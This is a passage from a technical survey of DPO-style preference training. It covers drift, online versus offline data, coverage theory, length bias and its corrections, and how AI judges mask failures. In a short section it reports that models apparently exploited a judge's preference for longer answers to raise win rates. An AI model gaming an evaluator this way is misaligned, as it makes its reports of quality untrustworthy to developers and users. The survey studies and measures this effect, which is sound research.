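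The judges have to disagree because otherwise a larger margin would always lower the DPO loss, which would then have no minimum. The first row shows that the reference model is already at a minimum, so training on both comparisons together would leave it there. The example therefore shows that the loss allows drift, but not that training causes it.

Training did cause drift in the toy model of text generation mentioned earlier. The model makes three choices with three options each, so it has only 27 possible sequences, and Rafailov and colleagues could calculate the probability of every one. They first trained the network on three sequences, 000, 110 and 222, and then on a single preference pair that ranked 110 above 000.

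The displaced probability became concentrated on a few sequences outside the pair. With IPO and SLiC, both sequences in the pair could lose much of their probability. In one DPO run the chosen sequence kept a large share, but repeats of the experiment distributed the probability differently. This would be expected if the loss has many minima and the path of training determines which one the network reaches. The trends were similar at $\beta=0.01$, 0.1 and 0.5.

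Rafailov and colleagues also offer a possible reason why a small $\beta$ makes the problem worse. One can think of a language model as assigning a value to each partial response, based on the possible next tokens:

$$V=\beta\log\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{q_z/\beta}$$

Here $q_z$ is the model's estimate of the reward from continuing with token $z$. Some tokens never appear in the data at that point, so nothing corrects their estimates. Suppose an unseen token has a reference probability of 1% and the model overestimates its value by 1, while every other token has an estimate of 0. The error adds 0.02 to $V$ when $\beta=1$, 0.54 when $\beta=0.1$ and 0.95 when $\beta=0.01$. With a small $\beta$, a single mistaken estimate can dominate $V$. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

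### Online training with the same preferences

If a fixed dataset causes the decline, sampling new responses during training should prevent it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training on summarization and three dialogue datasets, using the IPO loss for both. In the online runs, the model being trained generated the responses and a separate preference model labeled them. The preference model was trained on the same pairs that the offline runs used, so online training had no extra human judgments.

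Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth for quality, both to label the original dataset and to evaluate the final outputs. Most of the models they trained had 770 million parameters.

As KL divergence increased, quality rose and then fell in both the online and offline runs, so over-optimization also occurs in online training. In the online runs, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, which partly explains the decline. But at the same KL divergence, online training generally gave better results, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest on summarization and helpfulness.

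Tuning doesn't explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, but used a single configuration for online training. New prompts don't explain it either, because the test prompts came from the training set. Tang and colleagues then tested five other explanations.

| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
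|---|---|---|
| The offline data cover too few responses | Offline training on every response from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Offline training on pairs from the final online model | Slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline models rank responses too poorly | Comparison of ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
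| The loss compares two responses | SFT on the better response of each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The models are too small | Models of 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

Offline training on the responses from an online run, in their original order, reproduces that run because the model receives identical data at every step. Shuffling the responses slightly did no harm, but shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the benefit. The model seems to learn best from responses that it might currently write, and at the start of training it wouldn't write a response from late in the run.

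This evidence doesn't rule out coverage as a factor. When Tang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the better response, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of a rejected response. That fits the squeezing effect, which is strongest when the rejected text is very unlikely. For larger models, the gap between online training and shuffled data also narrowed on two of three datasets.

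The ranking results agree with those from the Reddit experiments. Offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online models stayed around or below 50% but still wrote better responses. Offline training improves a model's ranking of a fixed set of texts. Because online training keeps changing the texts, the model never becomes good at ranking any one set, but it still shifts probability toward better responses.

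Tang and colleagues also varied which models wrote the offline pairs. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked best. Pairs from two later online checkpoints did poorly, even when one checkpoint was much better than the other. They therefore suggest that offline training can do better if the data stay close to what the starting model writes.

### When on-policy data helps

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied tasks in which the best possible response was known. In one task, the true reward favored the shortest responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, and training on samples from more recent versions of the model led to faster learning and better results. In another, the reward favored responses near the average length, which the reference model already wrote, and using more recent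 samples made almost no difference. On-policy sampling is therefore most useful when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that drift depended on dataset size in a toy problem with ten-token responses. Training on a few prompts raised the likelihood of the chosen responses, but training on more prompts lowered it and shifted probability to responses outside the data. They point out that this extrapolation can produce good responses as well as bad ones, which helps explain why quality can rise before it falls.

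*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed with two rounds of DPO that sampling from the model doesn't always help. The offline responses came from UltraFeedback, the on-policy ones came from the model in training, and the same reward model labeled both. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
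|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Offline | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Offline | Offline | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Offline | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama always improved more when trained on its own responses, while Zephyr had to be trained on other models' responses before its own helped. Sun and colleagues conclude that diverse data matter most in an early stage of training and high-quality data matter most in a later stage.

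It may be enough to say, more simply, that Zephyr started out weak, so its own samples contained few good responses to prefer. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* makes the same general point, that online preference optimization is limited by what the model produces. The results for Phi-2 add little because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, and differences of one or two points could be noise.

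Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, emphasize the quality of the chosen responses instead. When they improved the chosen responses and left the rejected ones alone, performance rose consistently. Improving only the rejected responses changed little. At first sight this conflicts with the finding that pairs from a strong online model barely helped. Their formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss offers a partial explanation:

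$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. If the same strong model writes both, its distribution appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Only the preference between the two responses remains, so the formula doesn't account for how good both responses are. But it predicts that pairs from a better and a worse online checkpoint will work well, and Tang and colleagues found that they didn't. The formula assumes that the data cover every response, which is probably why it fails there.

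DPO may change the probability of a response missing from the data, but without any information about whether that response is good. Pan and colleagues also prove that a good response missing from the data keeps exactly the same probability during DPO. This can't hold for a language model, because its responses share weights, and unseen sequences gained probability in the tree experiment.

### Theoretical results on coverage

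Theorists describe this lack of information in terms of coverage. A dataset covers a policy if the responses that the policy would produce appear in it often enough to judge them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) uses this idea to analyze both offline and online training. According to the summary of its theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO and IPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Global coverage means that the dataset covers every policy the model could represent, including bad ones.

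No dataset of long responses has global coverage, so the theorem explains why DPO lacks a guarantee but doesn't predict how badly a given run will perform. The theorem is also compatible with the shuffling experiment, because responses from one online run cover only the policies along that run's path, a small fraction of all possible policies.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which keeps the offline DPO loss but adds a KL penalty measured on the model's own samples. It requires sampling during training but no new preference labels. In the three-response example, this penalty would distinguish the policies that DPO doesn't, because their KL divergences are 0, 0.41 and 1.08. HyPO can therefore limit drift, but it provides no information about which new responses are good.

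*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) treats coverage as changing during training. With large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO produces a better model, whose samples provide better coverage for the next round. An offline learner that samples only from the starting model can't benefit from this improvement. The data it needs grow at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes at least four times as many pairs.

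### Drift over several rounds

Iterated DPO, in which the latest model generates the responses for each new round, is a compromise between offline and online training. In theory, further rounds should keep helping if a judge provides useful labels.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. They ran three rounds on Llama-3.2-3B with prompts from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

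| Swapped labels | Test prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Anthropic-HH | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | Anthropic-HH | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | UltraFeedback | 54.2% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| 30% | Anthropic-HH | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | Anthropic-HH | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Performance improved in every round with correct labels, but peaked in the second round when 10% of labels were swapped. The 1.8-point drop on familiar prompts could be due to chance, since the test set had only 1,000 examples. The 6.3-point drop on UltraFeedback prompts is less likely to be due to chance, and is the most direct evidence here of degradation on new prompts. A developer who tested only on Anthropic-HH could easily have missed it.

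Part of the problem is that each round uses the previous model as its reference, so nothing holds later models close to the SFT checkpoint. An error from one round also becomes part of the next round's starting point. Fu and Xue therefore used a weighted average of all earlier models' parameters as the reference. With 10% of labels swapped, this raised the third-round win rate to 68.4% on Anthropic-HH and 58.7% on UltraFeedback. It also helped when the labels were correct, raising the result from 63.9% to 70.8%.

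Drift can occur even without a judge. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), the first round of DPO taught Qwen3-4B-Instruct a personality trait from 100 examples. Later rounds treated the latest model's responses as chosen and the original model's as rejected, whatever their quality. For two traits, "lucky" and "bliss", the trait generally held steady or grew stronger across rounds, and in some runs it became extreme. This setup treats any consistent difference between the new and old models as preferred, so DPO can keep amplifying it.

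Later rounds can also improve one quality while damaging another, as in the text-reconstruction task, where repetition grew. Zhao and colleagues ran up to six rounds on that task, stopped when validation gains became small, and chose the checkpoint by validation performance instead of using the last one. This protects only against declines in qualities that the validation score measures.

### Effects on new tasks

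There is much less evidence about new tasks. Pipano and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained models on other tasks only after one pass over the data, before DPO's summaries had started to deteriorate. DPO scored 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.925 out of 10 on the conversations in MT-Bench, close to SquaredPO's 29.2% and 7.924. They didn't report the starting model's scores. Testing the starting model and the four-pass checkpoints on the same benchmarks would show whether over-optimization on summaries also damages a model's ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

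## Answers that grow too long or too short

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer, and the increase can be much larger than the length difference between chosen and rejected responses in the data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using Pythia 2.8B and two datasets in which the chosen responses are only slightly longer.

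| Dataset | Average chosen response | Average rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | 5% |
| TL;DR | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | 8% |

After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers. When a user asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck, the SFT model answered "No", while the DPO model wrote more than a hundred words and ended with a remark about plastic packaging.

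Other datasets show growth of varying size. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), an early study of length in RLHF, reports that answers grew from 59 to 68 tokens, from 203 to 248 and from 100 to 164 after DPO. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) found that DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments, still added 96 tokens to the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 to those of an 8-billion-parameter model.

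### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The resulting loss, known as R-DPO, adds the length difference to the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

If the chosen response is longer, the loss attributes part of the preference to length, so the pair has less influence on training. With $\alpha=0.01$, the gradient factor starts at $0.27\beta$ when the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and at $0.73\beta$ when it is 100 tokens shorter. Under ordinary DPO, it starts at $0.5\beta$ in both cases.

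The penalty brought answer lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. At the same $\beta$, it made no statistically significant difference to the win rate against the chosen responses in the data, as judged by GPT-4. But when Park and colleagues compared runs with similar answer lengths, the penalty helped. Penalized runs with a small $\beta$ produced answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.5$, and their win rates were close to 20% better on Anthropic-HH and 15% better on TL;DR.

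The ordinary DPO runs in that comparison also had a larger $\beta$ and stayed closer to the reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty. It does show that a model can improve substantially without writing longer answers. In the Reddit summarization experiments, a length penalty failed to stop over-optimization, so controlling length doesn't solve that wider problem.

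### Bias in the labels

The simplest explanation for longer answers is that judges prefer them and the model learns this preference. A model can extend a weak trend beyond the data, so a gap of three or four tokens could be enough to double the length of an answer. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward hardly depended on length for responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward for the model's own answers.

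Part of that correlation, however, comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. The reward is a sum over tokens, and in text sampled from the trained model, each token adds a positive amount on average. (The average total is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.) Longer samples would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the model had learned nothing about length. The 30% to 46% range is consistent with a learned length bias but doesn't measure its size.

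Ferrara and colleagues tested the role of labels more directly. MultiPref records which annotator made each judgment, so they could estimate each annotator's bias toward long responses, meaning those with at least 1.5 times as many words as the alternative. Their loss adds this bias to the margin when the chosen response is the long one and subtracts it when the rejected response is the long one. The adjustment removed about half of the lengthening, so the labels probably caused much of it.

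Ferrara and colleagues proved that the same votes could come from annotators who all overrate length or from long answers that really are better. Even perfect data on the annotators therefore can't show how much of their preference for long answers is bias, so someone has to decide how much of the extra length the model should keep.

Labels can also favor short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, penalized verbose answers instead. They sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a correct one. A developer who uses such a model to label preference pairs could train a bias toward short answers into the new model.

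### Summed log-probabilities

The loss itself can also depend on length, because it sums changes in log-probability over all the tokens. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the average change per token is 0.03 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. This can happen when both responses become more likely, with log-probability rising by 0.05 per token for the chosen response and 0.02 for the rejected one. It can also happen when both become less likely, with log-probability falling by 0.02 per token for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one.

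| Chosen and rejected lengths | Margin if both become more likely | Margin if both become less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 tokens | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 300 and 100 tokens | 1.3 | -0.1 |
| 100 and 300 tokens | -0.1 | 1.3 |

The advantage per token never changes, but the margin ranges from -0.1 to 1.3. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the case in the middle column, in which a longer chosen response inflates the margin. When both responses lose probability, as they often do in DPO, a longer chosen response deflates the margin instead, so the pair looks badly learned and gets a larger gradient.

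Longer responses contribute more tokens to the gradient, so they move the model more strongly toward long text when chosen and away from it when rejected. If these effects were symmetrical, they would cancel in a dataset balanced for length, and the loss would only amplify whatever bias the labels had. But making a long rejected response less likely doesn't necessarily make short answers more likely, since the lost probability can go to other long answers.

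Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, removes the imbalance by using the same number of tokens from each response. If one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100, it picks 100 tokens at random from the longer one and ignores the rest when computing the margin.

To test their explanation, they split UltraFeedback into 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, and trained Tulu2-13B on each set. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks and the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

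| Training pairs | DPO average | SamPO average | DPO on IFEval | SamPO on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chosen response | 51.0 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Shorter chosen response | 40.6 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |

Benchmark scores collapsed when DPO was trained on the pairs with a shorter chosen response, and SamPO mostly prevented this. This is good evidence that unequal token counts can do damage, but it doesn't show how they affect answer length. Likelihood displacement is a plausible explanation, because pairs with a longer rejected response tend to have high CHES scores, which predict a large fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

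SamPO had a mixed effect on length. Training on all of UltraFeedback raised Tulu2-13B's average answer from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and 339 with SamPO, so SamPO removed less than a third of DPO's increase. On Anthropic-HH, SamPO cut Pythia's average from 250 tokens to 113, but on TL;DR its summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54). Ferrara and colleagues also found that SamPO produced longer answers than DPO on MultiPref.

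### Reducing the weight of extra tokens

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, kept all the tokens but reduced the influence of those past the end of the shorter response. In their method, LD-DPO, the log-probability of each extra token counts only $\alpha$ times as much:

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k\le \ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})+\alpha\sum_{k>\ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

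Here $\ell$ is the length of the shorter response, and this $\alpha$ runs from 0, which ignores the extra tokens, to 1, which gives ordinary DPO.

The theoretical argument is weaker than the method. It applies the sensitivity ratio from *3D-Properties* to long responses, which have smaller probabilities, and overstates the imbalance for the same reason. The simpler argument about token counts doesn't have this problem.

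Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for three of them, listing average answer length in tokens and then length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, base model after SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 167, 8.4% | 326, 38.3% | 373, 34.1% |
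| DPO | 235, 12.6% | 393, 40.2% | 437, 35.6% |
| R-DPO | 155, 12.2% | 318, 41.1% | 365, 38.9% |
| SimPO | 194, 10.0% | 374, 39.1% | 430, 35.1% |
| SamPO | 200, 14.6% | 368, 40.8% | 399, 37.1% |
| LD-DPO | 144, 16.8% | 308, 44.0% | 356, 40.9% |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate for all six models. Liu and colleagues report that its answers were 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's, and on AlpacaEval 2 the reductions ranged from about 8% to 39%. They tried ten values of $\alpha$ for their own method but list a single setting for R-DPO and SimPO, which may have favored LD-DPO.

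Giving the extra tokens some weight worked better than ignoring them completely. The best $\alpha$ was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so the end of a long response evidently contains useful information about quality. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues applied the correction only to chosen responses or only to rejected ones. Each version shortened the answers by about 40 tokens, and using both shortened them by 85, so the correction matters as much for rejected responses as for chosen ones. This is surprising if verbosity comes mainly from raising the likelihood of long chosen responses, because the correction weakens the push against long rejected ones.

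Changing how the loss adds up tokens or correcting for the labels can therefore each shorten answers on its own, so both the loss and the labels seem to affect length. A cleaner test would be to run ordinary DPO on pairs balanced for length and measure the length of new answers.

### Dividing by length

Length normalization replaces the sum over tokens with an average. SimPO, the best-known example, also drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define its loss as

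$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen response must outscore the rejected one. Normalization matters more here than in DPO. If every token has a log-probability of -1, a 200-token response has a total of -200 and a 100-token response has -100. When the longer one is the chosen response, a loss based on totals would have to inflate its probability enormously to rank it first. The averages are both -1, so the comparison starts out even. In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-probability already makes every response start at zero, whatever its length.

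Developers can also keep the reference model and divide DPO's implicit reward by the number of tokens. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this version as more concise and more stable than ordinary DPO. But dividing by length changes the meaning of $\beta$. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the average with $\beta=5$, which is equivalent to ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$ for a pair of 50-token responses and $\beta=0.01$ for a pair of 500-token responses. The model can therefore move further from the reference on long answers.

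This may explain some of the disagreement over whether normalization helps. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added normalization to a DPO variant and found significantly worse results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. The paper notes that normalization effectively reduces $\beta$. When Meng and colleagues added normalization to DPO, it clearly helped only the Mistral base model, whose training pairs were strongly biased toward length. Developers still differ on whether to normalize. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), published a month before *Limite 1B*, describes DPO with ordinary summed log-probabilities.

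### Answers that become too short

The clearest case of excessive shortening comes from Lu and colleagues' experiments with SimPO. After SimPO training on Anthropic-HH, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers averaging 15 tokens, compared with 250 after DPO training and about 80 for the chosen responses in the data. One SimPO answer was just "Sure!", while the preferred response offered to provide links. On TL;DR, the SimPO model's summaries averaged 32 tokens, and some were ungrammatical. They won only 33% of comparisons with the SFT model's summaries.

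A likely reason is that short stock phrases consist of predictable tokens, so their average log-probability is high. Without a reference model, the loss doesn't account for how likely these phrases were before training. But SimPO doesn't always shorten answers this much. In the same study, it increased Tulu2-13B's average answer length from 262 tokens to 336 and reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 421 to 375. The outcome depends heavily on the model, the data and probably the settings.

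Length penalties can also make answers too short. In theory, R-DPO's penalty multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$ for each token. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the values Liu and colleagues used, ten extra tokens make a response about 150 times less likely unless a higher reward offsets the penalty. In their experiments, the Llama-3 base model gave shorter answers after R-DPO than before preference training. Ferrara and colleagues found that R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of DPO's lengthening but reversed the preference for long answers, so the model favored short ones.

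In other tests, the same penalty shortened answers very little. Lu and colleagues' R-DPO model averaged 246 tokens on Anthropic-HH, against 250 for DPO. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found only a limited reduction in length from adding R-DPO to several rounds of DPO. Even ordinary DPO's effect on length varies between studies. Lu and colleagues saw almost no change in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (421 tokens before and 422 after), while Liu and colleagues saw an increase from 326 to 393 with the same model and dataset.

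The evidence that preference training makes answers harmfully short is thin, resting mainly on one loss and one small model tested on two datasets. An answer shorter than the SFT model's isn't necessarily too short, as LD-DPO's high win rates show. The evidence that length is unstable across models, datasets and corrections is much stronger.

### Effects on mathematics and code

Shorter answers can also be less accurate. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the Ling models, found that DPO with length regularization produced shorter answers but performed worse overall than ordinary DPO, particularly in mathematics and coding. The Ling developers suspect that hard problems need detailed solutions and that regularization weakens the training signal from those solutions.

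R-DPO's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a correct solution is 100 tokens longer than a wrong one. With $\alpha=0.05$, the length term adds 5 to the margin and reduces the pair's initial gradient factor from $0.5\beta$ to about $0.007\beta$, so the model would learn almost nothing from that pair. The Ling report doesn't give its regularization strength or any scores for this comparison, so it's hard to say how general the result is.

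*FuseChat-3.0* (2025) reports the opposite for length normalization. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 42.6 before preference training, 46.2 after ordinary DPO and 47.3 after length-normalized DPO, with the largest gains in mathematics and coding. The two results are compatible because a penalty favors the shorter response in every pair, whereas normalization puts both on the same scale and lets a long correct solution count fully. Normalization can still hurt mathematical performance, however. In Lu and colleagues' tests, SimPO reduced Tulu2-13B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 40.6 to 29.6, while DPO raised it to 43.4.

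Human evaluation suggests that a correction can reduce verbosity without hurting reasoning. Lu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on about 480,000 preference examples, and 30 annotators judged whether its answers were acceptable. On logic and math questions, they accepted 84% of SamPO's answers, compared with 73% of DPO's.

### Predicting drift from the preference pairs

A developer can check for length bias before training by counting the preference pairs in which the chosen response is longer. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, use the term "conflict pairs" for pairs whose chosen response does worse on a separate criterion, such as brevity, correctness or safety. When the criterion is brevity, conflict pairs make up 57% of HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, and 58% of TL;DR.

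Conflict pairs push the model toward longer responses and matching pairs push it back. Liu and Yan compare the total size of the two pushes, where $\Delta c$ is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's:

$$\rho^*=\frac{\sum_{\text{matching}}|\Delta c|}{\sum_{\text{conflict}}\Delta c}$$

A value below 1 predicts "constraint drift", in which the model gets worse on the separate criterion. If the chosen response is 100 characters longer in 57 of 100 pairs and 94 characters shorter in the other 43, the ratio is 4,042 to 5,700, or 0.71, the same as for HelpSteer2. If the chosen response were only 50 characters longer in the 57 conflict pairs, the ratio would be 1.42 and the model should drift toward shorter responses, even though most pairs still favor the longer one.

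The formula assumes that all pairs have the same gradient weight, which is exactly true only at the start of DPO. It also assumes that learning a conflict pair changes the expected length by about as much, per character of length difference, as learning a matching pair.

To test the prediction, Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times on each dataset, varying the average weight of the conflict pairs. The table shows the results for HelpSteer2.

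| Weight of conflict pairs | Change in expected length | Probability of the chosen response within the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -46 characters | 0.489 |
| 0.3 | -30 | 0.532 |
| 0.5 | -15 | 0.550 |
| 0.7 | -5 | 0.560 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | +20 | 0.566 |

The drift disappeared at a weight of about 0.76, close to the predicted 0.71. On TL;DR it disappeared at 0.43, while the predicted value was 0.59. Removing the conflict pairs prevented drift, but the model lost much of what it could have learned about preferences. Liu and Yan's method, CoDPO, therefore reduces the weight of the most severe conflicts and adjusts the margin during training with a term similar to R-DPO's penalty.

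The ratio correctly predicted whether the criterion would worsen on all six datasets tested. This was a fairly easy test, because five had more conflict pairs than matching pairs and the sixth had only 2.5% conflict pairs. For length, a ratio below 1 means only that the chosen responses are longer on average, which anyone can check without the theory. The new contribution is the estimate of how much to reduce the weight of conflict pairs.

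Liu and Yan didn't measure the length of new answers, which is the larger limitation. Their expected length averages the lengths of the two responses in each dataset pair, weighted by the model's relative probability of each. By this measure, DPO on TL;DR added one character, while Park and colleagues found that a different model's new summaries doubled in length on the same dataset. The ratio can detect bias in the pairs but can't predict how far a model will extend it. Liu and Yan's figures for ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 are also inconsistent, with a drift of 20 characters in one comparison and 59 in another.

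### How judges hide the problem

Most of these studies measure quality with an AI judge, and such judges often favor long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers. When the judge and the training labels share this preference, longer answers raise the score and look like an improvement in quality. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, the judge's ranking of the methods followed the length of their answers.

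The bias can also make training appear finished sooner. In Park and colleagues' run on Anthropic-HH, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. With the length penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak came from exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers, before the model had learned subtler preferences.

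One solution is to compare answers of similar length, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) did for Tulu 2 models before and after DPO.

| Model | Gain in win rate from DPO, ordinary comparison | Gain at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Tulu 2 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| Tulu 2 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Length inflated the gains, but at least two-thirds of each gain remained. DPO had improved the answers as well as lengthening them.

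AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate corrects for answer length statistically. It fits a model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length between the two answers, then estimates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. The correction can change which method looks better. In Meng and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO, which uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model, had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% against 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% against 26.8%).

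The correction removes the judge's average preference for length, but it doesn't show whether an answer is the right length for the person who asked. After SimPO training, Gemma-2-9B-it's average answer grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters, yet its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. Judges can also reward answers that are too short. On Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 preferred SimPO's 15-token answers to the SFT model's in 79% of comparisons. Evaluators should therefore report average answer length alongside even a high win rate, and read some of the answers.

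## Detecting failure during training

Offline preference optimization generates no text during training, so a standard training log records only how the model scores responses already in the dataset. It can't show whether the model's own answers have become longer, more repetitive or less accurate. To stop training before the answers get much worse, a developer needs either a warning sign in those scores or a way to check the model's answers during training.

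Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such signs in two of Cohere's Command R chat models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six regularization settings for each. The hinge loss compared the responses' average log-probabilities per token without a reference model, but an extra term encouraged the model to keep the chosen response's likelihood above its value under the reference model. Each run made at most one pass over either UltraFeedback (62,600 pairs, or about 2,000 updates) or a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs that included code, tool use and several languages.

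To track quality, the researchers had the models answer 433 prompts. A private reward model scored each answer and a competitor's answer, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The win probability is $\sigma(r_v-r_c)$, where $r_v$ is the trained model's score and $r_c$ the competitor's, so a one-point lead gives a 73% win probability. This measure relies on the reward model's scores rather than human preferences, but the researchers could compute it every 50 updates.

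### Likelihood and answer quality

Win probability was highest when chosen responses had a moderate likelihood. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve fit this relationship with about 25% less error than a straight line. Checkpoints that combined the highest likelihood for chosen responses with the lowest for rejected ones did not perform best. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps between the two likelihoods could coincide with a falling win probability after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback.

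Models with a higher chosen likelihood were better at recalling facts on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The scoring exaggerates this advantage because it measures word overlap with a short reference answer. On a question about where Dakar is, "Senegal" scored 100%, while a correct two-sentence answer scored 8.7%. But when GPT-4o judged correctness on Natural Questions, all the scores rose and the trend remained.

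Models with a lower chosen likelihood wrote more varied answers, as measured by the number of distinct runs of one to five tokens across all prompts. Shi and colleagues attribute early gains in win probability to this variety and later losses to too much of it. That is plausible, but variety and quality could both depend on how far the model has moved from its starting point.

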